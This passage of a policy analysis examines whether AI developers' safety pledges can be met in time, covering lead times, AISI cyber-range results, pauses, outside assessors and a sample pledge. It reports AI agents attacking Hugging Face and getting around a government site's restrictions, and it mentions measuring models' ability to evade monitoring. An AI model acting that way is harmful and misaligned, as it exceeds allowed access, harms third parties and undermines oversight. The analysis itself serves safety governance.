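Outsiders were best able to check the July incident. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike as an adviser and asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, for an independent assessment. Their 91-page analysis found that roughly 700 agents had directly attacked Hugging Face. According to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, OpenAI's own report had left this number out, though the company confirmed it. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at 7 to 13 July, so their remit excluded the missed warnings of the preceding weeks and the repairs that followed.

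The threshold itself was harder for outsiders to assess. The Michael Dukakis Institute, a US think tank, credits OpenAI with disclosing an unusual amount, including facts against its own interest, but objects that the company both defined Critical and judged whether Astra met the definition. Customers could see the release date and the restrictions on their accounts, but had to trust what OpenAI said about which training runs it had paused, how many workloads were waiting and how much the monitoring cost.

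Even the people affected by a failure could learn of it late. In June, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government statistics site. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patient records. The Australian authorities did not hear about the incident until September, according to TechSpot, by which time Astra was already on sale.

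## How to judge whether a pledge can be kept in time

We can roughly work out OpenAI's shortfall because most of the dates are now public. Anyone judging a pledge in advance has to estimate both the lead time and the warning time. The lead time can be estimated from comparable controls. The warning time depends on how fast models are improving, how soon the developer notices, and when it starts work. Both estimates are uncertain, so the best we can do is give the probability that the safeguards will be late and how late they are likely to be.

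### How fast models are improving

Cybersecurity has some of the best recent evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges and records whether a model can take them over without human help. The table combines AISI's report of the first success, in April 2026, with two later AISI posts, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

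| Published in 2026 | Simulated network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones: small and weakly defended, about 20 hours' work for a human | Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to succeed |
| May | The Last Ones, and Cooling Tower, which no model had solved | A newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 and 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy: better defended, with no deliberately planted way in | GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded; GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run |

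AISI spent five months building Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI's chief executive had expected models to take much longer to break into the network. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (Geo News, 2026) quotes the British AI minister as saying that no solution had been expected until 2027. But OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so a model that could break into the harder network probably existed about five months after the first success on the easy one. A developer that started work in response to the April result would have had about five months of warning.

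The jump was also abrupt. On the Zero Energy network, Sol failed every attempt and Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, so nobody saw a period of occasional success. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and there were no human defenders, so the result doesn't show how a real company would fare. AISI still regards its findings as a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

Task length is a broader measure. Researchers estimate how long tasks would take a human expert, then find the longest ones a model can complete with a given reliability. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months for cyber tasks. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two models it tested exceeded both trends. For software tasks, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November update put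 the task length for frontier models at about a human work week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

We can turn a doubling time into a forecast:

time to threshold = doubling time × log₂(task length at threshold ÷ task length now)

If models can now do a week's work, a month's work is two doublings away and a year's work (about 50 weeks) is 5.6 doublings away.

| Doubling time | Until a month's work | Until a year's work |
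|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 7 months | 20 months |
| 4.7 months | 9 months | 27 months |
| 8 months | 16 months | 45 months |

A developer has this much warning only if it starts serious work today. Warning times can also shrink quickly. In November 2025, a planner using AISI's estimate of the doubling time would have expected the three doublings needed to reach a threshold to take 24 months. With the estimate AISI made three months later, the same three doublings would take only 14 months.

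### Benchmarks and real work

No developer defines its thresholds by task length, so the table is only useful if the tasks resemble the dangerous ability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that they often don't. He compared forecasts based on METR's benchmark with internal OpenAI and Google data on how AI performs in their own work. At 80 percent reliability, the forecast task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

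A factor of 33 is about five doublings. Even if models improve as fast at real work as on the benchmark, they would reach any given task length about 18 months later in real work, which is as long as many safeguards take to build. Naam's evidence matters most for thresholds such as automating AI research, where much of the work is messy and hard to check. It matters less for hacking, because a model gets immediate feedback on whether it has broken into a system and can keep trying until it succeeds.

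The benchmarks are also running out of difficult tasks. In January, METR (2026) moved to a new set of tasks and lowered its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. It noted that few tasks in the new set were still too hard for the latest models. AISI's longest cyber task takes a human 12 hours, and the best models almost always complete it. AISI can still calculate a task length only because it limits how much text a model may process per attempt, and it acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. AISI states that its trends can't show when AI will reach a particular threshold.

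### Releases and tests

Developers usually check most thoroughly for dangerous abilities when they are preparing a release. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, a safeguard that takes 18 months to build has to be ready for a model about seven releases ahead, which may behave differently from any model the safeguard's designers could study. Tests timed to releases can also miss a jump in ability. AISI had already tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview when a later version solved Cooling Tower.

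Testing on a fixed schedule also delays the discovery of new abilities. If a developer tests every six months, the interval Anthropic adopted in 2024, an ability that appears at a random time goes unnoticed for three months on average. Task length that doubles every 3.6 months more than triples between tests. If the developer starts building a safeguard only after noticing the ability, and the work takes 18 months, the model will go 21 months on average without adequate protection, unless the developer withholds the model.

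A test can also miss an ability the model already has. Anthropic reviewed its first year of testing and found that some evaluations had not used basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. The company thought it was unlikely that it had greatly underestimated its models' abilities.

Outsiders usually learn of a result later still. METR (2026) recorded its observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them on 9 November, 47 days later. An outsider who assumes the threshold was crossed on the publication date will therefore overestimate the warning time.

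### Why it is hard to date a crossing

Even a developer that tests often may be unable to say what day a model crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models, for example, came to pass most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing these tests didn't show that the risk was high either, because a model that answers exam-style questions about viruses won't necessarily help a novice handle one.

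To find out, Anthropic supported a trial in a real biology laboratory, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish, so even a clear result would have described an older model. If the trial had found no danger, Anthropic would still have had to guess about its current model, and if it had found danger, the company would have learned that the threshold had been crossed some time earlier. Anthropic calls the stretch between proof of no danger and proof of danger a "zone of ambiguity".

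In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its AI research thresholds, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It had already decided not to rely on that judgement alone, and to write a report on the risk of sabotage by every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This is a sensible way to handle ambiguity when the safeguard takes little work, because a report written too early wastes only some staff time.

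Different tests can also support different conclusions about whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI judged that Astra met its definition of a Critical model, which refers to attacks on well-protected targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that success on its hard challenges rose from 17 percent for Sol to 39 percent for Astra, but that neither model solved any of the hardest challenges, which Irregular calls Elite. A reader who takes Elite as the threshold would conclude that Astra had not crossed it. AISI's result on Zero Energy later supported OpenAI's judgement.

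Vague wording makes this worse. The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, reviewed the first frameworks in *Scaling AI Safely*. It objected that reasonable people will disagree about phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance". It wanted thresholds expressed in numbers as far as possible, though it accepted that the science did not yet allow much precision.

The safest date to use when estimating warning time is the earliest one on which the developer could no longer rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. For Astra that was 6 August, and OpenAI confirmed the crossing less than four weeks later, on 1 September. In biology, however, Anthropic has been unable since at least May 2025 to determine whether a threshold has been crossed. A pledge to act when a model "reaches" a threshold could fall due either when the developer can no longer rule out a crossing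 or when it confirms one.

### Calculating the chance of a shortfall

If the lead time L is longer than the warning time W, the shortfall is L − W. Both times are uncertain, so we need a range for each.

As an illustration, suppose L and W are independent and each has a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This distribution suits project times because they can't be negative and sometimes run very long. L has a median of 18 months and a log standard deviation of 0.5, so there is a 10 percent chance that the work takes less than about 9 months and a 10 percent chance that it takes more than about 34. W has a median of 12 months and a log standard deviation of 0.6, which puts the same 10 percent cutoffs at about 6 and 26 months.

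The safeguard is late when L is greater than W, or equivalently when ln L − ln W is greater than zero. That difference also follows a bell curve. The calculation has three steps:

1. The mean of the difference is ln(18 ÷ 12) = 0.405.
2. Its standard deviation is √(0.5² + 0.6²) = 0.781.
3. The mean is 0.405 ÷ 0.781 = 0.52 standard deviations above zero, and a bell curve has about 70 percent of its area above that point.

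So the developer has about a 70 percent chance of a shortfall. In general,

P(L > W) = Φ(ln(median L ÷ median W) ÷ √(s_L² + s_W²))

where s_L and s_W are the two log standard deviations and Φ gives the area of the standard bell curve to the left of a value.

If the developer starts a year earlier, so that the median of W is 24 months, the chance that the safeguard is late falls to about 36 percent. For it to fall to 10 percent, the mean must lie 1.28 standard deviations below zero, so the median of W has to be 18 × e^(1.28 × 0.781), or about 49 months. A developer that wants to be 90 percent sure of having an 18-month safeguard ready in time therefore needs about four years of warning, because it has to allow both for the work taking longer than expected and for models improving faster than expected.

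The table varies the inputs. The last column shows the median warning time that would reduce the chance of a shortfall to 10 percent.

| Case | Median L | Median W | Chance of shortfall | W needed for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 18 months | 12 months | 70% | 49 months |
| Earlier start | 18 months | 24 months | 36% | 49 months |
| Work goes twice as fast | 9 months | 12 months | 36% | 24 months |
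| Work and AI progress both go twice as fast | 9 months | 6 months | 70% | 24 months |
| Rebuild across the organisation | 40 months | 12 months | 94% | 109 months |
| Access limit | 1 month | 3 months | 8% | 3 months |
| Both log standard deviations halved | 18 months | 12 months | 85% | 30 months |

Better forecasting raises the chance of a shortfall in the last row, because the developer is less likely to have enough time by luck. But it also cuts the warning needed for 90 percent confidence from 49 months to 30, which makes it much easier to plan realistically.

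The length of the wait also matters. In the starting example, when a developer is late, the average delay is about 13 months. Doubling the warning time halves the chance of being late, but only reduces the average delay in late cases to about 11 months. Being willing to pause only briefly therefore helps less than we might expect. A developer prepared to wait up to three months would still break its pledge about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 29 percent for one prepared to wait up to a year.

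Two of the assumptions are questionable. L and W may not be independent, since a developer racing to finish a model may reach the threshold sooner and also have fewer engineers to spare for safeguards. A lognormal distribution also assumes that the work eventually succeeds. If there is a 10 percent chance that nobody can build the safeguard at all, the chance of a shortfall rises from 70 to 73 percent, and no amount of warning can bring it below 10 percent.

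### The sceptical argument

A sceptic can argue from three premises that pledges like these will fail:

- Good safeguards take a long time to build.
- Models reach thresholds with little warning.
- Developers won't pause for as long as the difference.

If all three premises are true of a safeguard, the developer will break its pledge or rewrite it. Karnofsky came close to accepting all three for security against state-backed thieves, and Anthropic did rewrite its pledge. But the premises are stronger for some safeguards than for others, so we have to test them for each one.

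### Do safeguards take too long?

The cases behind this premise come mostly from banks, government agencies and large companies. AI developers are smaller and younger than the big banks, with fewer old databases and past mergers. That should help most with rebuilds, where banks lost years to incompatible systems. It seems to help less with filters. Anthropic took about 20 months to put its ASL-3 safeguards in place, well within the range for comparable controls elsewhere. But AI developers replace their main product every few months, so they may have to retest or redesign a safeguard before they have finished it.

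A stronger objection is that AI now does much of the engineering. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how a single engineer supervising Claude took 11 days to move Bun, a program for running JavaScript with about 535,000 lines of code, from one programming language to another. Lead times from before 2026 could greatly overestimate how long this kind of work now takes.

But engineers can automatically check whether a rewrite does the same thing as the original. The builders of a new safeguard have no original to compare it with, and have to find out whether it stops people who are trying to get round it. Suppose writing software takes 8 of the 18 months in the example, and AI makes that part ten times faster. The lead time then falls to about 11 months, and the chance of a shortfall falls from 70 to 45 percent.

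The same AI also speeds up the development of more dangerous models. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on benchmarks had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain, but it had no decisive evidence. If the warning time shrinks by the same factor, from 12 months to just over 6, the chance of a shortfall goes back up to 75 percent. Faster engineering helps a developer keep its pledge only if it speeds up the safeguards more than the models. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky accepts that AI might greatly boost safety work, but he doesn't think anyone can be confident enough of this to promise a pause if it fails.

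Finally, some safeguards only restrict access, and these can be ready within days or weeks. With a median lead time of one month and three months' warning, there is an 8 percent chance that they won't be ready in time, so the premise is clearly false for this class. OpenAI relied on such limits when it gave Astra's strongest cyber functions only to a small group of testers. However, customers lose the restricted functions while the limit lasts, so the developer loses about as much as it would in a partial pause. Restricting access also doesn't protect the weights against a skilled thief or make the model safe for the people who still have access.

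### Is the warning too short?

Recent evidence mostly supports this premise. In AISI's results, about five months passed between a first success on a weak network and a model that could take over a strong one. OpenAI had roughly 33 days with Astra.

A developer can lengthen its warning time by starting work on controls before any test gives cause for concern. With another year, OpenAI could have built its monitoring and its isolated research systems without rushing.

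Starting early is hard if nobody has decided what to build. Anthropic left its later safety levels largely undefined in 2023 for this reason. It also expected some of the safeguards to be beyond any one company, and hoped governments would help once models became visibly dangerous. In its account of the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic says government action had been slow. A company could have many years of notice for safeguards like these and still have little useful work it could do alone.

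Naam's evidence gives some reason for optimism about thresholds that depend on messy, real-world work. A developer could use the extra 18 months but would be unwise to count on them. Naam's figures describe how two companies use AI in their own work and don't measure any particular dangerous ability.

### Will developers wait?

In February 2026, Karnofsky wrote that he did not expect any frontier company to pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. OpenAI later paused for two weeks in the summer and for 11 days in September. These pauses show that a leading developer will accept a delay of weeks, although an actual break-in prompted much of the first one.

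They are weak evidence that a developer would wait for a year. Competitive pressure grows with the length of a pause, because other developers catch up. On cyber tasks, AISI found that models with freely downloadable weights were 4 to 7 months behind the leading ones, compared with 6 to 10 months in its 2025 tests. The comparison covered models up to February 2026 and may not hold for later ones. If the gap is about that size, a two-month pause keeps the ability out of general circulation for most of that time. If a developer pauses for 13 months, anyone may be able to download an equally capable model long before it resumes.

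This weakens the case for a long pause where the danger is misuse by the public. It matters less for a model that might escape its developer's control, because a rival's progress does not make the developer's model safer to run.

Ambiguous evidence also makes pausing harder. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act with it, but its evidence was too uncertain to make a strong case. A developer that can't show that its model is dangerous will also struggle to justify a year's delay to its investors.

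So the sceptical argument fails for a simple access limit, but it is convincing for a rebuild, such as security against governments, when models are within a year or two of the threshold. In the table, such a rebuild has a 94 percent chance of being late, probably by years. A misuse filter that a developer begins two years ahead is more likely than not to be ready in time.

### Pledges that help without binding

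Karnofsky argues from Anthropic's work on its ASL-3 filters that a pledge may be worth having even if the developer wouldn't wait. He also describes a useful side effect of the company's report on how it met the ASL-3 standard. When someone proposed weakening a filter, colleagues would point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

A pledge like this can shorten L by adding staff to the work and lengthen W by starting the work sooner. In the starting example, a pledge that brings the start forward by six months raises the median of W to 18 months and lowers the chance of a shortfall from 70 to 50 percent. These effects don't depend on whether the developer would really have stopped.

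The objection is sound, but it means the pledge is less useful to outsiders. A government that relies on a promise to pause needs to know that the pause will happen, and a good effort that ends late leaves it unprotected. A pledge also speeds up the work it names, possibly by slowing other work at the company. Karnofsky worries that the ASL-3 pledge drew attention away from more ordinary security work and towards protecting the weights, and he is unsure whether resistance to jailbreaks deserved all the effort it received.

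### A checklist for judging a pledge

Where a developer has published no answer to one of these questions, it is safer to assume an unfavourable one.

1. **What exactly triggers the pledge?** Look for a named test and a score, or at least a described task. If the trigger is a "substantial" increase in risk, ask who decides what is substantial.
2. **Does the duty begin when the developer can't rule out a crossing, or only when it has confirmed one?** In biology the two could be more than a year apart.
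3. **Must the safeguards be ready for training, for use by staff, or for release?** The earlier the stage, the shorter the warning time.
4. **Which safeguard will take longest?** Estimate its lead time from comparable controls, and split it up if it combines, say, a filter with a rebuild.
5. **Does any part depend on unsolved research, a supplier or a government?** If so, add a separate chance that it never arrives.
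6. **When did serious work start?** A budget, a team and finished components are better evidence than an announcement. If work hasn't started, the warning time hasn't either.
7. **How soon could a model cross the threshold?** Use at least two rates of progress, and check whether the benchmark resembles the dangerous task.
8. **How long could the ability go unnoticed?** Add the interval between tests to the time the developer needs to analyse them, and ask whether it tests models that only its staff use.
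9. **What is the chance of a shortfall, and how long would the wait be?** Put the medians and ranges into the formula, then repeat the calculation with a lead time twice as long.
10. **Has the developer ever paused for that long?** If its longest pause was two weeks, a pledge that implies a year's wait needs other support, such as a law or an agreement with competitors.
11. **What would release it from the pledge?** Check for competitor clauses, and for the power to change the threshold or the safeguard shortly before the deadline.
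12. **What will it restrict while it waits?** A temporary access limit can cover part of a shortfall, if the developer has prepared it and knows which uses it will cut off.
13. **Who outside the company can check that the safeguards work?** Ask what the reviewers can see, whether they may attack the safeguards themselves, and how soon they can publish.

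## How to write a commitment that allows for lead time

A developer can answer most of the checklist's questions in the text of its pledge. It has to choose when work on the safeguards starts, what it will do while they are unfinished, and who checks that they work.

### Start work below the danger level

Amazon promises in its framework that when tests show a model has crossed a critical threshold, the development team "will apply appropriate safeguards", according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A team that waits for this test result before starting work has no warning time. To avoid this, a developer can set a second, lower threshold at which work must begin. The distance between the two is the buffer, and its size should depend on the lead time:

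buffer = 2^(time needed ÷ doubling time)

Suppose a safeguard takes 18 months to build and the developer tests its models every six months. The developer may then need 24 months of lead time. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated for cyber tasks in February 2026, that length will grow about 34-fold in 24 months. If the danger begins when a model can do a year's work, the developer has to start building the safeguard when models can do about a week and a half's work.

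The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If it is 3.6 months, METR's figure for software tasks, the buffer is about 100-fold, and the developer should have started when models could do half a week's work. Models have already passed that point, so the developer should skip the lower threshold and start now. The formula also allows no extra time for delays.

Cheap, simple tests are good enough for the lower threshold. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper explains that such tests are usually easier than the dangerous task, so a model that does badly on them probably can't do the task itself. A model that does well may still be harmless, but the result is reason enough to start work on controls. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the leaders, also begins with low-cost tests and has "pre-hazard" thresholds as well as hazardous ones.

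In *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Ayobami (2025) proposes a rule that doesn't require choosing a buffer size. For the highest risk level, the duty would apply if a model might reach that level before the next round of tests. This protects against a model jumping to that level between tests, but looking six months ahead is not enough for a safeguard that takes 18 months to put in place.

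A company that starts early may spend money on safeguards its models won't need for years. It can limit the waste by starting with groundwork that any version of the safeguards would require, as Deloitte advised companies to do for the GDPR.

### Put dates on the preparation

A developer can also promise to finish parts of the work by certain dates, whatever its tests show. Anthropic's roadmap does this, and the Basel capital rules did it with annual steps. Each Basel step made banks safer even without the next one. But most of the benefit of a rebuild comes at the end, so the developer has to choose milestones that outsiders can test.

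The hypothetical firm that keeps model weights in 60 places could promise to list all the places within two months, put 30 of them under the new access system within a year, and put all 60 under it within four years. At each stage, an assessor could try to copy a dummy file from a few of the places the firm says are finished. A milestone such as "publish a security plan" is easier to meet but gives little idea of when the weights will be safe.

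Milestones don't work if the company can quietly move or drop them. The company should keep each one on a public list with its original date, even after replacing it with something better. The Basel Committee's progress reports showed how late the banks were with their risk data, but they gave only totals, so no individual bank had to explain its score. A report on AI safeguards should name the company and the milestone. The company may have to withhold the details from the public, since a list of unfinished defences would help attackers.

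Bank supervisors also have a penalty they can scale to the size of the problem. The Basel Committee's risk-data principles list extra capital requirements among the tools for dealing with banks that are slow to comply. Until it repairs its systems, a bank under this requirement has to fund more of its business with shareholders' money, which is expensive. The tool is largely untested on risk data because supervisors relied mostly on persuasion. An AI developer could copy the idea by moving a fixed share of its training computers to safeguard work for each month a milestone is late.

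### Name measures that can start within days

Even a well-planned safeguard may be late, so the pledge should name restrictions that the company can impose in the meantime. OpenAI imposed such restrictions when it limited code execution on its research computers and restricted Astra's strongest cyber functions. Karnofsky's paper also raises the possibility of promising not to publish the weights of a model that has the dangerous ability. This takes no time to set up, but the company has to decide before publishing the weights because it can't recall them afterwards.

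For each restriction, the company should write down who switches it on, how long that takes, and which customers and staff lose access. It should also practise switching the restrictions on, since OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September when it was needed. Preparing the list takes little work, but using the restrictions may drive customers away and leave security teams without a tool they need to defend themselves.

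A temporary measure can also remove the pressure to finish the permanent one, as may have happened with the banks' manual corrections to their risk data. The pledge could therefore give each restriction an expiry date, by which the company must either have the permanent safeguard working or withdraw the model altogether.

### Prepare to pause

Before the 2025 Paris summit on AI, OpenAI (2025) explained that its board has a Safety and Security Committee that can delay a release until the company resolves safety concerns. A committee is suited to decisions about releases, which take weeks, but it is too slow when a model in training reaches the internet. For that case, whoever is on duty needs the power to stop the run without asking anyone. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI has gone further since September, and that its systems now stop the work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has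 reached the internet.

Restarting should be harder than stopping. If the same engineer can do both, a pause may end because people want to get back to work. A pause may also drag on needlessly if nobody has written down what restarting requires. The structured safety documentation that OpenAI proposed in September could set those requirements. The company described full safety cases, like those the aviation and nuclear industries use, as a goal. A good start would be a simpler rule that work can restart only when staff have found the cause, the repair has survived an attack, the stop system has worked in a drill, and someone with no responsibility for the launch has agreed.

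Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's leaders wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". A developer can limit the harm a pause does to its business by planning which other work its computers will do in the meantime, and by not promising customers a release date that depends on an unfinished safeguard. It should also tell its investors how long a wait it has planned for.

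Some developers will refuse to promise a general pause. Anthropic's chief executive still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he wants it to slow down. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). A promise to hold back one model until one safeguard works requires much less of a company and is easier to believe.

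### Let outsiders test the controls

In autumn 2026 both companies began letting outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it planned to give people from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. In October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

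OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the four assessors. Its protocols include rules on the scope of each assessment, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outsiders "employee level" access, but the pilot programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

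Assessors inside a company could report when a control began to work, a date usually missing from the public record. They would need to be able to attack the control and review its past alerts. They would also need some freedom to choose what they examine, which the reviewers of OpenAI's July incident lacked. Even then, a favourable report wouldn't be proof, just as a clean audit wasn't under Sarbanes-Oxley.

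Outside testing takes up staff time and gives more people access to secrets worth stealing. Developers will want to redact some findings, often with good reason. The pledge can still guarantee that the assessor may publish whether the control passed, and on what date, without the company's permission, since this would reveal almost nothing to a competitor.

### Share thresholds between companies

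A commitment is easier to keep if rivals have to stop at the same point. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes common limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. The calculation starts from the loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each word (or part of a word) that actually came next:

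perplexity = e^loss

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea but listed three drawbacks. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The comparisons he makes between OpenAI's models, reported in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), show how much this matters:

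| Model | Loss | Anthropic's score for general ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

Kaplan has three objections to a limit on loss. First, it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model. Second, a developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. Third, companies might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. He would also track models' ability after training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

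In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that scores from different companies aren't directly comparable, because the companies divide text into units differently and train on different data. In OpenAI's own figures, perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed most of the progress in those years. He still finds the measure useful, as do some METR staff.

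Perplexity may be more useful as an early warning than as a limit. Kaplan says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and a developer knows it before starting reinforcement learning. If perplexity is unexpectedly low, the developer could bring its tests forward and restrict access.

The proposal has larger gaps than its choice of measure. As Constantin points out, OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen if one didn't. A common limit also doesn't establish when developers should start building the safeguards. If every developer waits until it is close to the limit, they will all be late and will share an interest in moving the limit.

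Banking has a precedent for common tests. Before the financial crisis, American banks designed the hypothetical recessions they used to test their own finances. After the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Federal Reserve gave them all the same scenarios, though they could still estimate their losses with their own models. Ayobami recommends a similar step for AI, with regulators defining each risk level by tasks that a model can or can't do. A public body would then choose the threshold, instead of each company setting one that suited it.

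Such an agreement could take years. The latest Basel rules are late partly because each authority was watching the others. Who should write the limits is also an open question. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei called for a slower pace. OpenAI wants Congress to pass mandatory requirements and is willing to build voluntary standards until then. A company can adopt a common threshold voluntarily now, but this will do little to restrain a competitor that rejects it.

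### Firm promises and flexible goals

The best argument for firm promises is that dates without penalties slip. Deadlines slipped for small companies under Sarbanes-Oxley, but not for airlines fitting cockpit doors. Ayobami argues that developers should fix the action for each risk level in advance, rather than just say they may pause if necessary. Karnofsky himself wrote in 2024 that nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

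Supporters of flexible goals have two good replies. A severe penalty gives the company a reason to decide that its model isn't dangerous, and Karnofsky felt that pressure at Anthropic. A rigid target may also bind the company to the wrong measure. Karnofsky warned in a 2024 paper that many of the tests and safeguards of the time might look ill-conceived a year or two later. A limit on perplexity written in 2023, for example, would have become outdated.

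Both problems are smaller if the firm part of the promise covers things the company controls and doesn't have to interpret, such as when it starts work, how many people it assigns and what it restricts in the meantime. Someone outside the company should judge whether the model has crossed the threshold. How much else the company can firmly promise depends on the risk control.

| Control | What to promise firmly | What to leave flexible |
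|---|---|---|
| Access limit | In force within days of the trigger | Exemptions for vetted users |
| Staff procedure, or a technical measure with a known fix | A completion date and an outside test | Very little |
| Filter that engineers still have to design | Start date, staffing, and no release until it passes an outside attack | The design; the completion date, given as a range |
| Rebuild, such as securing weights against governments | Start date, tested yearly steps, access limits until it is finished | The order of work and the final date |
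| Safeguard that depends on unsolved research | A budget and regular public reports | The method and the date |

For the controls in the last two rows, few people will believe an open-ended promise to wait unless a law or an agreement with competitors supports it. The company would do better to promise less and say openly that it might go ahead without the safeguard.

A commitment should include a rule for changing its flexible parts. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before declaring that it had met the standard, and a change that late looks bad even if there is a good reason for it. If a company has to announce any weakening three months ahead, and can't apply it to a model that has already set off a trigger, it can still correct mistakes but can't weaken the commitment to escape a deadline.

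### Rewriting a vague pledge

In September 2026 OpenAI's head of global affairs promised that the company would "slow or stop the development or deployment of systems we cannot sufficiently safeguard" when going ahead would pose an unacceptable risk (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). He refers readers to the Preparedness Framework, which has thresholds and names the people who decide. But the promise itself contains no test and no date, so OpenAI could claim to have kept it whatever happened.

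Suppose a smaller developer wants to make the same promise about hacking. Its best model can't yet take over even a weakly defended test network of the kind AISI builds. It could write the following, with numbers that are only illustrative:

1. The company will start work on a filter against hacking requests on 4 January 2027, with 12 full-time engineers. It expects to finish between October 2027 and January 2029, most likely by 30 June 2028.
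2. A first version will check all customers' requests by 30 June 2027. For each month that it is late, the company will move 5 percent of its training computers to safeguard work until the first version is running.
3. Every month, an outside assessor will test each new model, including those that only staff use. The assessor will make 30 attempts on a weakly defended network and 30 on a well-defended one, and will publish the results within 30 days.
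4. If a model takes over the weak network even once, the company will restrict its hacking functions to vetted customers within three days.
5. If a model takes over the well-defended network even once, the company will not release it, whatever competitors do, until the assessor has attacked the finished filter for 200 hours without getting usable help.
6. The head of safety can impose these restrictions alone. Only a board committee can lift them, after the assessor has published a verdict.
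7. The company will announce any weakening of this pledge 90 days ahead. The change will not apply to a model that has already taken over either network.

The number of attempts matters because a model may succeed only occasionally. If its true success rate is 10 percent, there is about a 35 percent chance (0.9^10) that it will fail all ten attempts and the test will miss the capability. With 30 attempts, that chance falls to about 4 percent.

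A reader can also use the dates to estimate how long the promise might delay a model. Among the leading models, about five months passed between the first success on AISI's weak network and a model that could take over the strong one. If this company's models followed the same path, with the first success in August 2027 and the second in January 2028, it would have to hold back the second model until the filter was ready. That would take about six months if the filter arrived on schedule, or about 13 months if it arrived at the end of the range. Before publishing the pledge, the board should decide whether it would accept that wait. If it wouldn't, the company can hire more engineers now or make a weaker promise.
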